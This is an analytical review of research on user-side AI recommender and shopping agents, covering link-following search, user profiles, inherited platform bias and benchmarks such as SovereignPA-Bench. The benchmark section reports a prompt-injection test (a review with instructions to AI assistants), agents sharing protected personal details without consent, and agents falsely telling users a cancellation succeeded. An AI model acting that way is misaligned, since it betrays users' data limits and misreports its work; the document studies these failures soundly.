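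AgentRecommender, which Sato published in September 2026, gives both jobs to a language model. The user states a requirement in ordinary words, and the agent works as follows:

1. It reads the related items on the page the user has opened. These are the first candidates.
2. The model sees the names of the candidates whose pages the agent has not yet opened, together with the requirement, and picks the most promising one.
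3. The agent opens that item's page in the background and adds its related items to the candidates.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed budget of B pages. The model then chooses the final K items from everything collected.

The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna on a low-effort setting, with K = 10 and B = 8, so the model could choose from up to 90 candidates instead of 10. If the first list had no horror films, the model could still open one early on, because it can usually identify a film's genre from its title.

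Sato ran each test with 100 randomly chosen users, starting from the last item each had watched, played or reviewed. The catalogues held 3,883 films, 1,052 music artists and 23,927 household products. Sato compared the results with those from the platform's unchanged list and from iAgent, the re-ranking agent by Xu and colleagues.

| Test | Platform | iAgent | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|---|
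| Share of film lists with five old and five newer films | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Average number of film genres in the list | 5.51 | 5.51 | 8.94 |
| Average number of artist genres in the list | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.34 |
| Share of product lists with five cheap and five expensive items | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

With 100 users, chance could move the two success rates by roughly ten percentage points either way, so the improvements are far too large to be luck. AgentRecommender got most of the benefit with a limit of one extra page, which was enough to do much better than the platform in all four tests. More pages generally helped further, except with prices, where the success rate levelled off at around 0.6. An agent that read each price on the page, instead of guessing it from the product's name, would avoid this plateau.

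iAgent matched the platform exactly because it received ten items to fill ten places. Whatever order it chose, the list contained the same ten films, with the same dates and genres. The comparison therefore demonstrates the ceiling on re-ranking, but it reveals nothing about how good iAgent is at ranking. A re-ranker that received the same 90 candidates might have done as well as AgentRecommender. Testing one would show how much of the improvement came from the wider search and how much from the final choice.

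All four tests also measure only variety, so a perfectly balanced list of films that the user would hate would get full marks. Sato expects the candidates to stay relevant because each is only a few links from the starting item, and suggests telling the model to choose only closely related ones. That is plausible, but there is better evidence that Consul's lists are relevant, since Sato measured its recall and had people judge its lists.

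The search is also slow. The agent can't open its eight pages at once, because each choice depends on what the last page showed, so a full search takes eight page loads and nine calls to the model, one after another, while the user waits. When this is too slow, Sato suggests searching saved pages, as RecCycle does. A smaller budget would also help, and the tests suggest it would lose less than one might expect.

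### The links belong to the platform

The platform in Sato's tests was a simulation with no advertising, house brand or other commercial motive, so λ in the formula was zero. It used a standard method that places items near each other when the same people tend to choose them, and it recommended the nearest items. Its lists were narrow because people who watch one new film tend to watch others.

The tests therefore show that an agent can broaden a narrow list. Some of the earlier ones also show that a user-side method can bring little-known items into view, which counters popularity bias. None of them shows that an agent can escape a platform's favouritism, because none of the platforms tested favoured particular items.

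On a real site, favouritism can affect the links as well as the first list. Amazon's sponsored links favour its own brands. In *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing*, they featured 16 of the 17 private-label products, and the paper reports that Amazon appeared to be giving sponsored links more space. An earlier audit, *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021), also found that these links favoured Amazon's brands.

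An agent that follows every link could even make the bias worse. If a shop links to its own garlic press from hundreds of pages, the agent will keep finding that press. PrivateRank would treat it as similar to everything, since its imaginary visitor would keep landing there, and a language model might take the repetition as a sign of quality. Besides ignoring sponsored links, the agent should list each candidate only once, however many pages link to it.

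Even biased links can sometimes lead to an item the platform has demoted. The shop may demote the sturdy press in a search for garlic presses, where it competes with the house brand, but still show it beside a potato ricer, where the shop has nothing of its own to promote. If the shop removes the press from every panel, no chain of links will reach it. The agent would then have to search for it by name, perhaps one the model learned from reviews elsewhere.

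A small change to Sato's experiment would test this. The simulated shop could add λ times its own gain from each item to that item's score, in both the first list and the links. Because the researcher would know each item's true value to the user, they could measure how much of the lost value the agent recovers as λ rises, which the balance of film dates can't show.

### Searching other sites

Another shop has different house brands, so it has a different reason to favour one press over another. If the agent pools the lists from several shops, the sturdy press stays hidden only if all of them hide it. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines the agent's task to include combining the candidates it receives from every platform the user belongs to. In a simulation, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* that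 asking every shop greatly increased the chance of finding a suitable product, though adding still more shops made the agent less likely to shortlist it.

The idea also works for reading and social media. Lazar and colleagues imagine an agent that gathers new research from preprint servers, blogs and specialist forums, so that its user no longer has to visit X to find the papers people are discussing there. It could also keep track of friends across several networks. Many blogs and journals publish a plain list of everything new, so an agent may not need a platform's recommender to find their material.

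Searching more widely creates problems that don't arise on a single site. The agent must recognise when two shops are selling the same product under different names, and compare prices that may or may not include delivery. Every shop it asks learns what the user wants. The agent will also read more text from unknown sources, some of it written to mislead agents, and it can no longer rely on one platform's checks against fraud. Some sites will require an account or refuse automated visitors, and whether the agent may visit them anyway is partly a legal question.

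A new site also has no data on the user, so its first suggestions may be poor. In *Solving the Cold Start Problem on One's Own as an End User*, Sato (2025) presents an algorithm that lets users carry their preferences over from another service without the new site's help.

Pooling works best against biases that differ from site to site, such as a shop's preference for its house brand, which rival shops have no reason to promote. It works less well against biases that all the shops share. If every shop earns a larger commission on expensive presses, or ranks by number of reviews, every list will be biased the same way, and a cheap new press may be missing from all of them.

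## Recording what the user wants

An agent that has gathered listings for ninety garlic presses from several shops still needs to know which one its user would like. It can follow an instruction given for that purchase, apply standing rules, build a profile from the user's history, or ask the user questions. Most designs combine several of these. The profile needs the most care because it can reintroduce the platform's influence even though the platform doesn't run the agent.

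### Instructions for one occasion

An instruction such as "a press for someone with weak hands" expresses a need that no purchase history contains. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a film recommender that accepts such requests and adds a term for them to the usual score:

score = usual score + w × how well the item fits the request

Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with this system and eight with genre and decade filters alone. On a seven-point scale, they rated how easily they could express their preferences at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without. Films they had already watched made up 5 percent of the recommendations with requests and 15 percent without. The researchers designed the method for platforms, which would normally choose w, but in a user-side agent the user can choose it.

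People leave a lot out of their instructions, sometimes on purpose. One participant kept a request vague because she didn't want "exactly what I want". Others know what they dislike when they see it but can't describe it. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people who were not programmers built personal filters for YouTube comments by labeling examples, writing rules, and describing unwanted comments to a language model. Describing the comments worked best overall, but participants found it easier to label examples when their preferences were intuitive, and easier to write rules when they wanted to avoid a particular topic or event. They struggled to refine their filters with all three methods, and the language-model filters often stopped improving within five minutes. An agent should therefore accept a few examples when its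 user can't describe what they want.

### Standing rules

A user who records a rule such as "never recommend war films" doesn't have to repeat it. To follow the rule, the agent has to recognise which films it covers, and that can be hard. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) added sentences like this to written profiles of film viewers and checked whether the relevant films moved in the ranking. It tested 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as the death of a dog, and measured the chance that a film with a given genre or warning ranked above a film without it.

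When the profile asked for less of something, a language model lowered that chance by only 2.7 percentage points on average. The reduction grew to 16.8 points when the researchers told the model which films had the attribute, so much of the failure came from missing information about the films. Current models have more of this information than the small 2024 model tested, but any model can lack information about an obscure product.

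A faster method, which compares the profile and the film description by numerical similarity, raised the chance by 4.7 points, the opposite of what the user asked. This probably happened because any mention of a topic, even a negative one, makes the profile more similar to films about it. For a firm exclusion, it's safer to check each item and remove those that break the rule than to mention the rule in a profile and hope the ranking reflects it.

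Rules and remembered facts can also expire without anyone cancelling them. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning next week's commute should not suggest cycling, even though the user never said they had stopped. The researchers hid 400 such changes in long conversations and asked about each in three ways: directly, through a question that assumed the old fact was still true, and through a request that depended on the new one. The best model they tested got 55.2 percent right. Stronger models have come out since, but the errors often came from design as much as from lack of knowledge, because systems retrieved the new fact and then failed to act on it. The researchers suggest that whenever an agent saves a new fact, it should check which older ones that fact overturns.

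### Profiles learned from history

A profile records regular tastes that people don't think to mention, without any effort on their part. Xu and colleagues' agent generates one from the user's history and feedback. The largest check of such profiles' accuracy comes from a platform. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests based on a person's recent activity, and the system keeps those that enough of the activity supports. The person can then see some of the list and add or remove interests.

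When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5 percent as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29 percent were passing interests. Viewing without interest therefore accounts for roughly 5 percent of all the interests displayed.

That is a modest error rate, but people can reject only the entries that look wrong to them, and an entry that looks right may not improve recommendations much. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well a profile seemed to represent someone and how well it worked.

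### How the platform's favour enters the agent's memory

A user's history records what they chose from the options the platform displayed. For example, a shopper who likes a shop's own brand and a rival brand equally might, 60 percent of the time, buy whichever is listed first.

1. The shop lists its own brand first in 80 of 100 searches.
2. The shopper buys the house brand in 48 of those 80 searches and in 8 of the other 20, which makes 56 purchases.
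3. An independent agent reads this history and notes that its user prefers the house brand.
4. The agent now lists the house brand first every time. The shopper buys it in 60 of the next 100 searches, which seems to confirm the profile.

Listing the two brands in random order would have led to 50 purchases of each. Although the agent has no tie to the shop, it leads to more purchases of the house brand than the shop's own biased ranking did.

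*LLM Biases* (Han, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the mistake in step 3. When a model can't observe what drove a person's choices, it may put too much weight on a few past events and draw overconfident conclusions from them. Here the unobserved cause is the item's position on the page. The agent's own suggestions can cause the same problem. *EchoTrace* (2026) describes how a language-model recommender's suggestions can mix with the user's real history in the next prompt, so that the model relies on its own earlier output.

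Meta's figures show that a user's history can record content they were merely shown as content they like. The figures don't show that this exposure served Meta's interests, and no published study seems to have measured how much commercial bias a user-side agent inherits from such histories.

### Reducing the inherited bias

An agent that has a record of where each item stood on the page can correct for position. It divides each purchase by the probability that the shopper would choose an item in that position. In the example, the house brand scores 48/0.6 + 8/0.4 = 100. The rival, which the shopper bought 32 times from second place and 12 times from first, scores 32/0.4 + 12/0.6 = 100, so the correction removes the false preference for the house brand.

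Statisticians have long used this correction, but it seems no one has published a test of it in a user-side agent. The correction needs a record of positions, which a list of past orders doesn't contain but a browser add-on could save. It also needs a good estimate of how much position affects this user's choices. It can't help with products the shop never displayed, because the user had no chance to choose them.

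A cruder method is to record how the user came to each item. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation of recommendation over time, separates choices that follow a recommendation from those people make on their own. An agent could do the same and give more weight to an item the user searched for by name than to one they chose from the top of a page. But even independent choices are limited to items people know about, and the platform may have influenced earlier which items those are.

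Explicit feedback helps because it concerns the item itself. A user who says after a month that a product's hinge is weak gives the agent better evidence than the purchase did. But people can comment only on what they have tried. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) makes the same point about recommenders in general, which receive feedback only on the items they recommend.

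Users can also correct the profile, and their corrections should last. In Meta's system, an explicit edit overrides anything the model infers later. This works well for an entry that is plainly wrong, but the shopper in the example might read "prefers the house brand", remember buying it 56 times and agree. After years of use, the preference may even have become real. A cautious agent would record why the user liked a product, such as its solid hinge, and leave out the brand unless the user names it.

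### How often a faithful agent has to ask

Asking the user can settle what instructions and history leave open, but each question takes some attention, and an agent that asks before every step saves its user little work. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) measures both how faithfully an agent acts and how often it interrupts. Liu released the benchmark in July 2026 and later rebuilt it from scratch, replacing the original results.

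In the benchmark, one program simulates a booking or shopping platform and another simulates a user who answers every question truthfully. The agent receives a request, standing instructions, a dated list of the user's preferences and 12 personal details, such as an address and a passport number. The platform offers six options. The agent should book the cheapest one that meets the user's requirement, share only what the service needs, and ask before sharing two named details. One option is a decoy that meets the requirement and has the highest rating but costs 10 to 25 percent more.

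Liu created 192 situations across 16 kinds of service, from flights to plumbers. Each runs once as a control and nine more times with a single change on either the user's side or the platform's, so any consistent difference in behaviour comes from that change. The table gives the average effect on success across 17 models, using the 151 situations that Liu kept for testing.

| Side | What changes | Effect on success (percentage points) |
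|---|---|---|
| User | An older memory conflicts with the current requirement | 0 |
| User | The user is undecided and wants the agent to ask | −4 |
| User | The user adds a requirement partway through | +10 |
| User | The user repeats the requirement partway through | +2 |
| Platform | The decoy moves to the top with a "Sponsored" label | 0 |
| Platform | The decoy carries a scarcity warning and a countdown | −1 |
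| Platform | The checkout page pre-selects an optional extra | 0 |
| Platform | The form asks for two details the service does not need | −14 |
| Platform | A review of the decoy contains instructions to AI assistants | −8 |

To succeed, an agent must make the right booking, respect the user's limits on spending and data, and report truthfully what it did. Liu counts unnecessary questions separately. A question is necessary if the user is undecided, the service needs one of the two protected details, or the price is above what the agent may approve alone. The same question can therefore be necessary in one version of a situation and unnecessary in the control version, where the memory already contains the answer.

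| Agent | Success (%) | Right choice (%) | Shared a protected detail without asking (%) | Unnecessary questions per task | Necessary questions asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 82 | 90 | 2 | 0.03 | 82 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53 | 65 | 9 | 0.17 | 70 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43 | 65 | 15 | 0.04 | 57 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 40 | 69 | 27 | 0.06 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39 | 71 | 30 | 0.18 | 43 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 60 | 25 | 0.61 | 47 |
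| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33 | 48 | 16 | 2.44 | 66 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 30 | 67 | 27 | 0.29 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28 | 49 | 23 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23 | 43 | 25 | 0.33 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23 | 45 | 25 | 0.68 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18 | 39 | 31 | 0.45 | 25 |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 15 | 37 | 21 | 0.62 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 12 | 29 | 30 | 2.84 | 23 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10 | 24 | 34 | 0.47 | 22 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 8 | 13 | 6 | 0.33 | 27 |
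| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2 | 13 | 34 | 1.45 | 6 |
| Simple program, asks only when necessary | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Simple program, asks before every step | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2.12 | 100 |
| Simple program, never asks | 51 | 95 | 38 | 0 | 0 |

The simple programs show that an agent can be fully faithful without asking unnecessary questions. More successful models generally asked fewer of them, partly because the smallest models kept repeating themselves. The models' most common failure was choosing the wrong option. They also skipped necessary questions, and in 22 percent of control tasks they sent a protected detail without asking. Even when the memory included an instruction to consult an undecided user, the models did so in only 46 percent of tasks, and the best model did so in only 42 percent.

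A conflicting older memory did almost no harm, but Liu's memories are dated and openly contradict each other, so the model only has to follow the newer one. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict those of Chao and colleagues. The improvement when a user adds a requirement is also less impressive than it looks, because the new requirement rules out the decoy and leaves only one suitable option.

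Requests for data affected the agents more than sales tactics did. When the form included two unnecessary "recommended" fields, agents sent an unneeded detail in 58 percent of tasks, up from 2.4 percent. The sponsored label raised bookings of the decoy only from 11 to 12 percent. Liu suggests the explicit rule to buy the cheapest suitable option may have protected the agents. The label would have more effect if the user asked for "a nice hotel" instead.

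A separate test of 288 cancellations shows how much one standing rule can matter. The platform offered discounts and pauses to users who wanted to cancel a subscription. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that rule, agents accepted one 168 times, nearly all of them in three models. In 184 of the 440 cases where an obstructed cancellation failed, the agent told the user the cancellation had succeeded.

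Liu also tried two remedies on two of the models. Listing the rules as a checklist raised the two models' success by 9 and 5 points. Hiding promotional labels, reviews and optional fields raised it by 5 and 4 points, but could not make an agent ask for consent.

Liu tested only models with downloadable weights and ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest commercial agents may do better. The benchmark's memory is also a clean list of the user's own wishes, so the benchmark cannot detect an agent that has learned the platform's preferences from a biased history.

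### Profiles that users can correct and take with them

In their paper on governable personalization, Liu and colleagues argue that people should be able to inspect their profile, revise it and carry it between services. They want it to record temporary goals, exclusions and limits on what the assistant may do, as well as tastes. They suggest writing it in ordinary language, with structured notes on how long each entry applies, how certain it is and where it came from. With a portable profile, a new shop could serve a customer well from the first visit, and customers could more easily leave an old one.

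They offer no experiments, but Meta's system provides some evidence that editing can work. On the day people declared new interests, they received a matching video for an average of 79.6 percent of those interests. They liked 11.6 percent of these videos, compared with 9.9 percent of other recommendations, but spent 10 percent less time on each. A platform that earns money from viewing time therefore has a reason to limit how much such edits affect recommendations, whereas a user-side agent does not.

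The effort required of users is a serious objection, since few people use even the settings platforms already offer. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, rewriting the whole profile changed the rankings more than adding a sentence did, but it would also require the most reading and editing. The Letterboxd participants did not find written requests significantly harder than filters, though they were film enthusiasts in a short paid study. An agent can reduce the work by proposing an edit when it detects a conflict, so the user only has to accept or refuse it.

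Privacy is harder to solve. Liu and colleagues warn that an assistant that sees many parts of someone's life can infer things the person never disclosed. They add that a portable profile needs selective sharing, limits on its use and a way to withdraw it, or it will recreate the old imbalance. The agents in SovereignPA-Bench often sent unneeded details when a form recommended them, so letting an agent decide alone what to share would be unwise.

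A portable record could also spread the platform's influence. If one shop's ranking produced the entry "prefers the house brand", the user may carry that preference to every other shop. Recording where each entry came from would let the agent give such entries less weight.

### Whether obeying the user narrows what they see

An agent that follows its user's wishes may show them fewer and fewer new things. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) distinguishes echo chambers, which arise when users reinforce their own interests, from filter bubbles, which arise when a system narrows what it offers. Users who stop relying on the platform's ranking might weaken the filter bubble but strengthen the echo chamber.

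*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment with 102 Americans. Half could see the political interests that a news recommender had inferred about them and adjust these with sliders. The others could only vote articles up or down. People with sliders were more likely than the others to move towards milder articles if they had started with extreme ones, and somewhat more likely to move towards the extremes if they had started with milder ones. Both groups ended up with less political variety in their news. Among people who started with moderately varied news, those who could only vote lost more variety than those with sliders.

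So neither giving people control nor taking it away ensures variety. The sliders also made people more aware of how narrow their news was, which gave them a reason to change it.

Users who want variety can ask for it, and a diversity instruction can improve a list if the candidates are varied enough. Older methods make the trade-off explicit. One common method, maximal marginal relevance, picks each next item by the highest value of

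a × relevance − (1 − a) × similarity to the closest item already picked.

With a at 1, it ignores variety, and lower values give variety more weight. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, instead told a language model in words to balance relevance with genre variety. On Amazon Prime Video data, this scored up to 14.1 percent higher than a conventional recommender on a measure that rewards both. That comparison does not show how much the instruction contributed. The instruction also has no setting like a, so a user who asks for "some variety" can't know how much relevance the model will give up.

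A diversity instruction also affects only the kind of variety it names. A list can cover five film genres and still consist entirely of the streaming service's own productions. Variety across broad categories can also hide narrowing within them, as the paper on information cocoons notes. Someone worried about platform influence should therefore ask for variety in who made or sells the items.

Some people don't know what they are missing and so can't ask for it. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) suggests mixing in a small share of items chosen without using the profile. An agent could label those items and let the user change the share. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) criticises the usual alternative, in which a system diversifies the list without telling users or giving them a say. Items chosen without the profile would also give the agent evidence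 about tastes missing from its records, provided the platform doesn't choose those items.

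## How an instruction-and-memory agent re-ranks a list, and what its tests show

Once an agent has candidates, an instruction and a profile, it has to rank the candidates. *iAgent* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of *InstructAgent*, describes a design that many later researchers build on or try to beat. The basic agent, also called iAgent, uses only the instruction and the user's history. A fuller version, i2Agent, adds a profile that it updates from the user's choices. The paper's tests show that the design is fairly good at picking out the item a user went on to choose, but they hardly examine whether it shields the user from the platform.

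### The five parts

i2Agent works through a series of prompts to a language model:

1. **Profile generator.** Before any request arrives, the model sees the user's history and two items, the one the user chose most recently and a random one they never chose. It guesses which one the user would want. It then learns the answer, along with the user's review if there is one, and writes or corrects the profile.
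2. **Parser.** The model reads the instruction and writes some background knowledge about what kind of item would suit it. It can also decide to search the web.
3. **Extractor.** The model picks out the parts of the profile and history that bear on this instruction.
4. **Re-ranker.** The model receives all of this, plus the title and description of each candidate, and puts the candidates in a new order.
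5. **Check.** The agent compares the new list with the platform's. If an item has appeared or disappeared, the re-ranker tries again with a reminder of the original list.

iAgent has only the parser, the re-ranker and the check.

In the paper's example of the profile generator, the model is given a novel called *Sidewinder* and a textbook on sound design in cinema, and it picks the textbook. It is then told that the user chose *Sidewinder* and wrote "lots of twists and turns", and it produces a profile of someone who enjoys thrillers and mysteries, which is reasonable. But the profile also includes guesses that the user may read at night and join online book clubs, for which the review gives no evidence. The agent went through only one round of this in the tests, so later choices could not correct such guesses.

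The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the user may never have come across the textbook, so not choosing it is poor evidence that they would dislike it.

The check reduced the share of Amazon book lists with invented or missing items from 12.2 to 0.4 percent for i2Agent and from 7.8 to 0.03 percent for iAgent. Xu and colleagues attribute i2Agent's higher rate to its longer prompts, which cause the model to lose track of the original list. A developer could remove the remaining errors with a few lines of ordinary code that delete invented items and add back missing ones. Neither the check nor this code can detect a bad ranking, because a list that wrongly puts the house brand first can still contain all the right items.

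### One request from start to finish

One of the paper's examples is a request for a feel-good, predictable book that offers "a refreshing break from the daily grind" and features athletic fashion for ordinary people. The request also compares reading to cinema and mentions the monotony of a society built around cars.

The parser turns this into advice to look for a light-hearted story with humour, friendship and a reassuring tone. When the authors let it search Google instead, it sent a sensible query but got back unrelated fragments about the philosopher Galen Strawson and the Jim Crow laws. They did not always use the search tool, partly to make their results easier to reproduce.

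The reader's history contains a romance and several mysteries. The extractor's output for this request describes someone who enjoys community, humour and light romance. If this is the same reader whose profile included thrillers and unexpected twists, as the matching headings suggest, the instruction has almost completely replaced the profile, though that may be what the reader wants today.

The re-ranker receives ten books in this order:

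| Starting place | Book | New place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Surrender, Dorothy* | 2 |
| 2 | *The Block* | 4 |
| 3 | *Ritual: A Very Short Introduction* | 7 |
| 4 | *The Collins Case* | 6 |
| 5 | *Love Handles (A Romantic Comedy)* | 1 |
| 6 | *Much Laughter, A Few Tears* | 5 |
| 7 | *Drinking at the Movies* | 9 |
| 8 | *Eternal Now* (sermons) | 10 |
| 9 | *The Guy to Be Seen With* | 8 |
| 10 | *A Merry Little Christmas* | 3 |

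*Love Handles* is the right answer. The model had little information besides the title, because the prompt cut each description off after about fifty characters. From the description of *Love Handles*, it could learn only that the writer was a bestselling author. The order is less convincing further down, where *The Guy to Be Seen With*, which sounds like another romance, ranked below an academic introduction to ritual. Such mistakes don't affect the test scores, which depend only on the position of the one correct item.

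### What the agent is meant to maximise

A conventional recommender predicts the user's next choice from their history:

next item = the item i with the highest P(i | history; ψ)

Here ψ stands for the model's parameters, which it learned from everyone's data. Xu and colleagues replace this with

next item = the item i with the highest P(i | history, instructions, outside information; ψᵤ)

where ψᵤ belongs to one user, u. This is how they express the claim that other people's behaviour does not influence the agent.

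In practice, all users share the same language model, and only the text in the prompt differs. Other users' behaviour therefore doesn't enter the profile, but the model learned about books from what many people wrote, and people write more about popular books. An agent of this kind can have its own popularity bias even if it doesn't use the platform's customer records.

The objective also keeps the platform's definition of success, which is predicting the user's next choice, even when the platform influenced that choice.

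### How the tests worked

No existing dataset paired instructions with choices, so Xu and colleagues made one, called InstructRec, from public reviews.

| Source | Users | Items | Interactions | Interactions per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 7,377 | 120,925 | 207,759 | 1.7 |
| Amazon films and TV | 5,649 | 28,987 | 79,737 | 2.8 |
| Goodreads (books) | 11,734 | 57,364 | 618,330 | 10.8 |
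| Yelp (local businesses) | 2,950 | 31,636 | 63,142 | 2.0 |

Each test held back a user's most recent choice and had the agent look for it among ten candidates. The other nine were random items from the same source, so random guessing would put the right item first 10 percent of the time. The right item was always on the list, so the tests avoid a limit that real re-rankers face, since they can't move an item up if it isn't on the list they receive.

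The instructions were written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rather than by users. The model read each user's review of the correct item and wrote the request that the user might have made beforehand. To vary the style, it wrote in the voice of a randomly assigned character, which explains the remarks about filmmakers and cars. Requests written this way risk revealing the correct item. In one of the examples the model worked from, a review praising the singer Keith Green becomes a request for a Christian rock album by Keith Green.

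To limit such leaks, the authors had a language model read each instruction and choose between the correct item and a random one. They kept every instruction on which it chose wrongly and an equal number on which it chose correctly but with low confidence. The model was therefore right on exactly half of the instructions they kept.

This filter biases the results in the opposite direction from the leak. It removed a request for a book about how submarines were built in the Second World War, a clear request that a real reader might make, but kept one for a "well-researched and informative narrative". Real instructions lack the hindsight of a review but are often more specific than the test instructions, so it's hard to tell whether the tests overstate or understate how useful instructions are.

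### Accuracy, and what the other methods could see

The table gives HR@1, the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the correct item first. SASRec predicts the next item from the sequence of earlier ones. EasyRec compares texts by numerical similarity, and AgentCF uses language-model agents that simulate both users and items.

| Source | SASRec | EasyRec | AgentCF | iAgent | i2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
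| Amazon books | 11.1 | 30.7 | 14.2 | 31.9 | 35.1 |
| Amazon films and TV | 34.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 38.2 | 46.4 |
| Goodreads | 18.5 | 13.9 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 31.0 |
| Yelp | 12.6 | 32.4 | 13.4 | 37.4 | 39.2 |

i2Agent beat all eight existing methods on all four sources. Across four measures of ranking quality, its average improvement over the best of them was 16.6 percent. This is a relative figure. For first place on Amazon books it means 35.1 percent instead of 30.7.

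The comparison favours the new agents because they had more information. Five of the eight other methods did not receive the instruction: SASRec, two similar models (GRU4Rec and BERT4Rec), AgentCF and another agent called ToolRec. The other three, EasyRec, BGE-Rerank and BM25, matched the instruction against the item text but did not receive the user's history. Only iAgent and i2Agent had both, and some of their advantage must come from that. A single plain prompt containing the instruction, the history and the candidates might have produced much of the same advantage.

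The comparison between iAgent and i2Agent is fairer, since both received the instruction and the history. The profile and extractor together added between 1.8 and 8.2 percentage points. The smallest gain was on Yelp and, with 2,950 users, could partly be chance. i2Agent also received a past review that iAgent did not, so the gains don't come only from better organised memory.

None of this shows that the agent is more accurate than a real platform. On Amazon books, SASRec, GRU4Rec, BERT4Rec and ToolRec all scored between 10.6 and 11.5 percent, barely above guessing. The first three learn from patterns in who chose what, but the average book in the dataset has fewer than two interactions. Amazon itself has far more data. When Xia and colleagues gave agents a list from a recommender that worked properly, an agent using a small model made the list worse.

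Random candidates also make the task easier than ranking real search results. The agent needs only a rough idea of someone's tastes to choose a romantic comedy over sermons and an introduction to ritual. When a shopper searches for a garlic press, the agent has to distinguish between the garlic presses on a page full of them.

### The advertisements

Xu and colleagues base their claim of protection partly on a test with advertisements. They took an item from a different source, such as a film, and inserted it at a random place in a list of books. They then measured

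FR@k = 1 if the advertisement ranks below place k, and 0 otherwise,

averaged over all lists. A high score means that the agent usually moved the advertisement out of the top k.

They do not state how many advertisements each list contained. If each list of about ten items contained one, a random order would score roughly 90 percent for k = 1, 70 percent for k = 3 and 50 percent for k = 5.

| Source and method | FR@1 | FR@3 | FR@5 |
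|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, one advertisement in ten | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Amazon books, EasyRec | 68.4 | 64.3 | 60.3 |
| Amazon books, i2Agent | 77.2 | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| Yelp, EasyRec | 76.5 | 66.5 | 57.2 |
| Yelp, i2Agent | 87.7 | 84.2 | 84.0 |

(A second table in the paper gives i2Agent's middle figure for Yelp as 86.2.)

i2Agent did better than the other methods, but on books it put the film first in nearly 23 percent of lists, more than twice as often as chance would. It did push the film into the bottom half more often than chance. Even if each list had two advertisements, a random order would keep them out of first place 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than i2Agent managed on books. Either the agent has an odd weakness for the advertisement, or the authors calculated the measure in some way that their definition doesn't reveal. In both cases "effectively removing undesired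 Ads", as they put it, is too generous.

A better score would still be weak evidence that an agent can resist commercial influence. An agent can reject a film in a list of books without knowing anything about the user, because it is the wrong kind of item. In practice, a shopper looking for a garlic press sees an advertisement for another garlic press, which may be a good one. The platform also chooses the advertisement's position carefully. The researchers placed their advertisements at random to avoid position bias, the tendency to choose an item because of where it appears in the list, but this also removed the advantage that advertisers pay for.

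### Popular items

The authors also report that i2Agent recommends more varied items "instead of focusing solely on popular items". Their evidence is a set of popularity-weighted scores, defined as

weighted score = (1 − σ(frequency of the item)) × ordinary score.

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives at least 0.5 for zero or any positive number. An item can't appear in the dataset a negative number of times, so the weight can't exceed 0.5. i2Agent found the correct Amazon book in its top three 53.5 percent of the time, so its weighted score should be at most 26.8, but the paper reports 64.7.

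The published scores therefore do not follow the published formula, and they add almost no information beyond the ordinary scores. On Amazon books, each method's weighted score for the top three is between 1.20 and 1.21 times its ordinary score, from ToolRec at the bottom to i2Agent at the top. If i2Agent were especially good at recommending obscure books, its score should have risen by a larger factor than the others. It does better on this measure because it is more accurate, and there is no sign that it favors popular items any less than the methods it beat.

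### Less-active users

Shared training data can serve people with little recorded activity badly, and Xu and colleagues argue that a personal agent protects them. They counted the most active 20 percent of users as active and everyone else as less active. These are the HR@1 figures for each group:

| Source | EasyRec, less active | EasyRec, active | i2Agent, less active | i2Agent, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
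| Amazon books | 32.9 | 28.7 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| Amazon films and TV | 35.2 | 35.5 | 47.3 | 44.7 |
| Goodreads | 14.4 | 14.1 | 32.7 | 29.8 |
| Yelp | 32.8 | 30.2 | 39.0 | 43.3 |

On Amazon books, less-active users already did better than active users by 4.2 points under EasyRec, and by about 4.6 under i2Agent. Both groups gained from the agent, but less-active users had no disadvantage to remove. On films and Goodreads, the two groups started almost level, and less-active users gained somewhat more. On Yelp, active users gained 13 points and less-active users gained 6, so the agent gave more help to the users who had more data.

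The authors think active users score lower because language models handle long histories poorly. This may be true of i2Agent, but it can't explain why active users also score lower with EasyRec, which was given only the instruction in these tests. Perhaps active readers choose more unusual books, or their reviews lead to vaguer instructions.

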